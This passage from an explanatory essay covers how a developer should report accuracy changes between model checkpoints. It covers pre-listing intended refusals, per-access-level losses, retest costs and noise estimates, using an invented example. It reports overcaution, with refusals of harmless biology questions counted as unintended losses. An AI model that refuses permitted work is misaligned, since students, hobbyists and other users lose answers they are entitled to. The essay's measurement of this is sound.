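Before seeing the results, the developer should list the questions it wants the model to refuse, so that it can't later excuse every refusal as intended. If three of the 22 refused questions are on the list, then 19 are unintended losses. Writing the list is hard because reasonable people disagree about dual-use questions and the developer is judging its own work. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark tests both whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and whether it answers harmless ones. An outside list like this is more convincing than the developer's own, though whoever writes it also has to decide which questions count as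 hazardous.

An intended loss can also affect people it was not meant for. Anthropic's two-level system is partly meant to address this, since an approved laboratory can use Mythos and avoid most of the restrictions. But a student or hobbyist who asks the same harmless question through Fable may still be refused. A report should therefore give the losses for each level of access.

### What it costs, and a shorter version

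Most of the fuller report needs no new data. A developer who has run both checkpoints on the same questions can get the gains, the losses and the subject table by matching the two results files. The retest column needs one more run of the old checkpoint. At Claude Fable 5.2's public price of $40 per million output tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes), a run of 1,000 questions with 2,000-token answers would cost about $80.

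That reply fails for long tasks. If an agent writes a million tokens per task, the same extra run would cost $40,000, and most research groups could not afford to ask every question many times. They need a version that works with one run of each checkpoint.

For the invented model, the shorter version could fit in a paragraph. On 1,000 questions, each answered once by both checkpoints, 110 answers went from wrong to right and 90 from right to wrong, a net change of +2.0 points (−0.8 to +4.8). Accuracy in biology fell by 25.0 points (−37.3 to −12.7), with 27 losses and 2 gains, and 22 of the losses were refusals. The developer didn't measure retest noise.

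Overall accuracy has not clearly changed, but it has fallen in biology and medicine and risen in mathematics. Noise that flips answers equally in both directions would almost never produce such lopsided counts. Most of the lost biology answers were refusals. The intervals are valid even with single runs, because the flips used to compute them already include the noise in the answers.

It can't show that training destroyed 90 right answers, that the model has permanently lost the ability to answer any particular question, or that history is unaffected. The twelve gains and twelve losses in history match what noise would produce in the fuller report, but without a retest they could equally be twelve facts learned and twelve forgotten.

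A developer with a little money left over should rerun the old checkpoint on a random sample of the questions. In the example, a sample of 200 would produce about 24 flips. Noise is equally likely to cause gains and losses, so half the flips, about 12, is an estimate of the losses due to noise. Scaled up to 1,000 questions, this is about 60 losses, with a 95% interval of roughly 36 to 84. The estimate is too rough to determine how many of the 90 losses are real, but it shows that noise could account for a large part of them.
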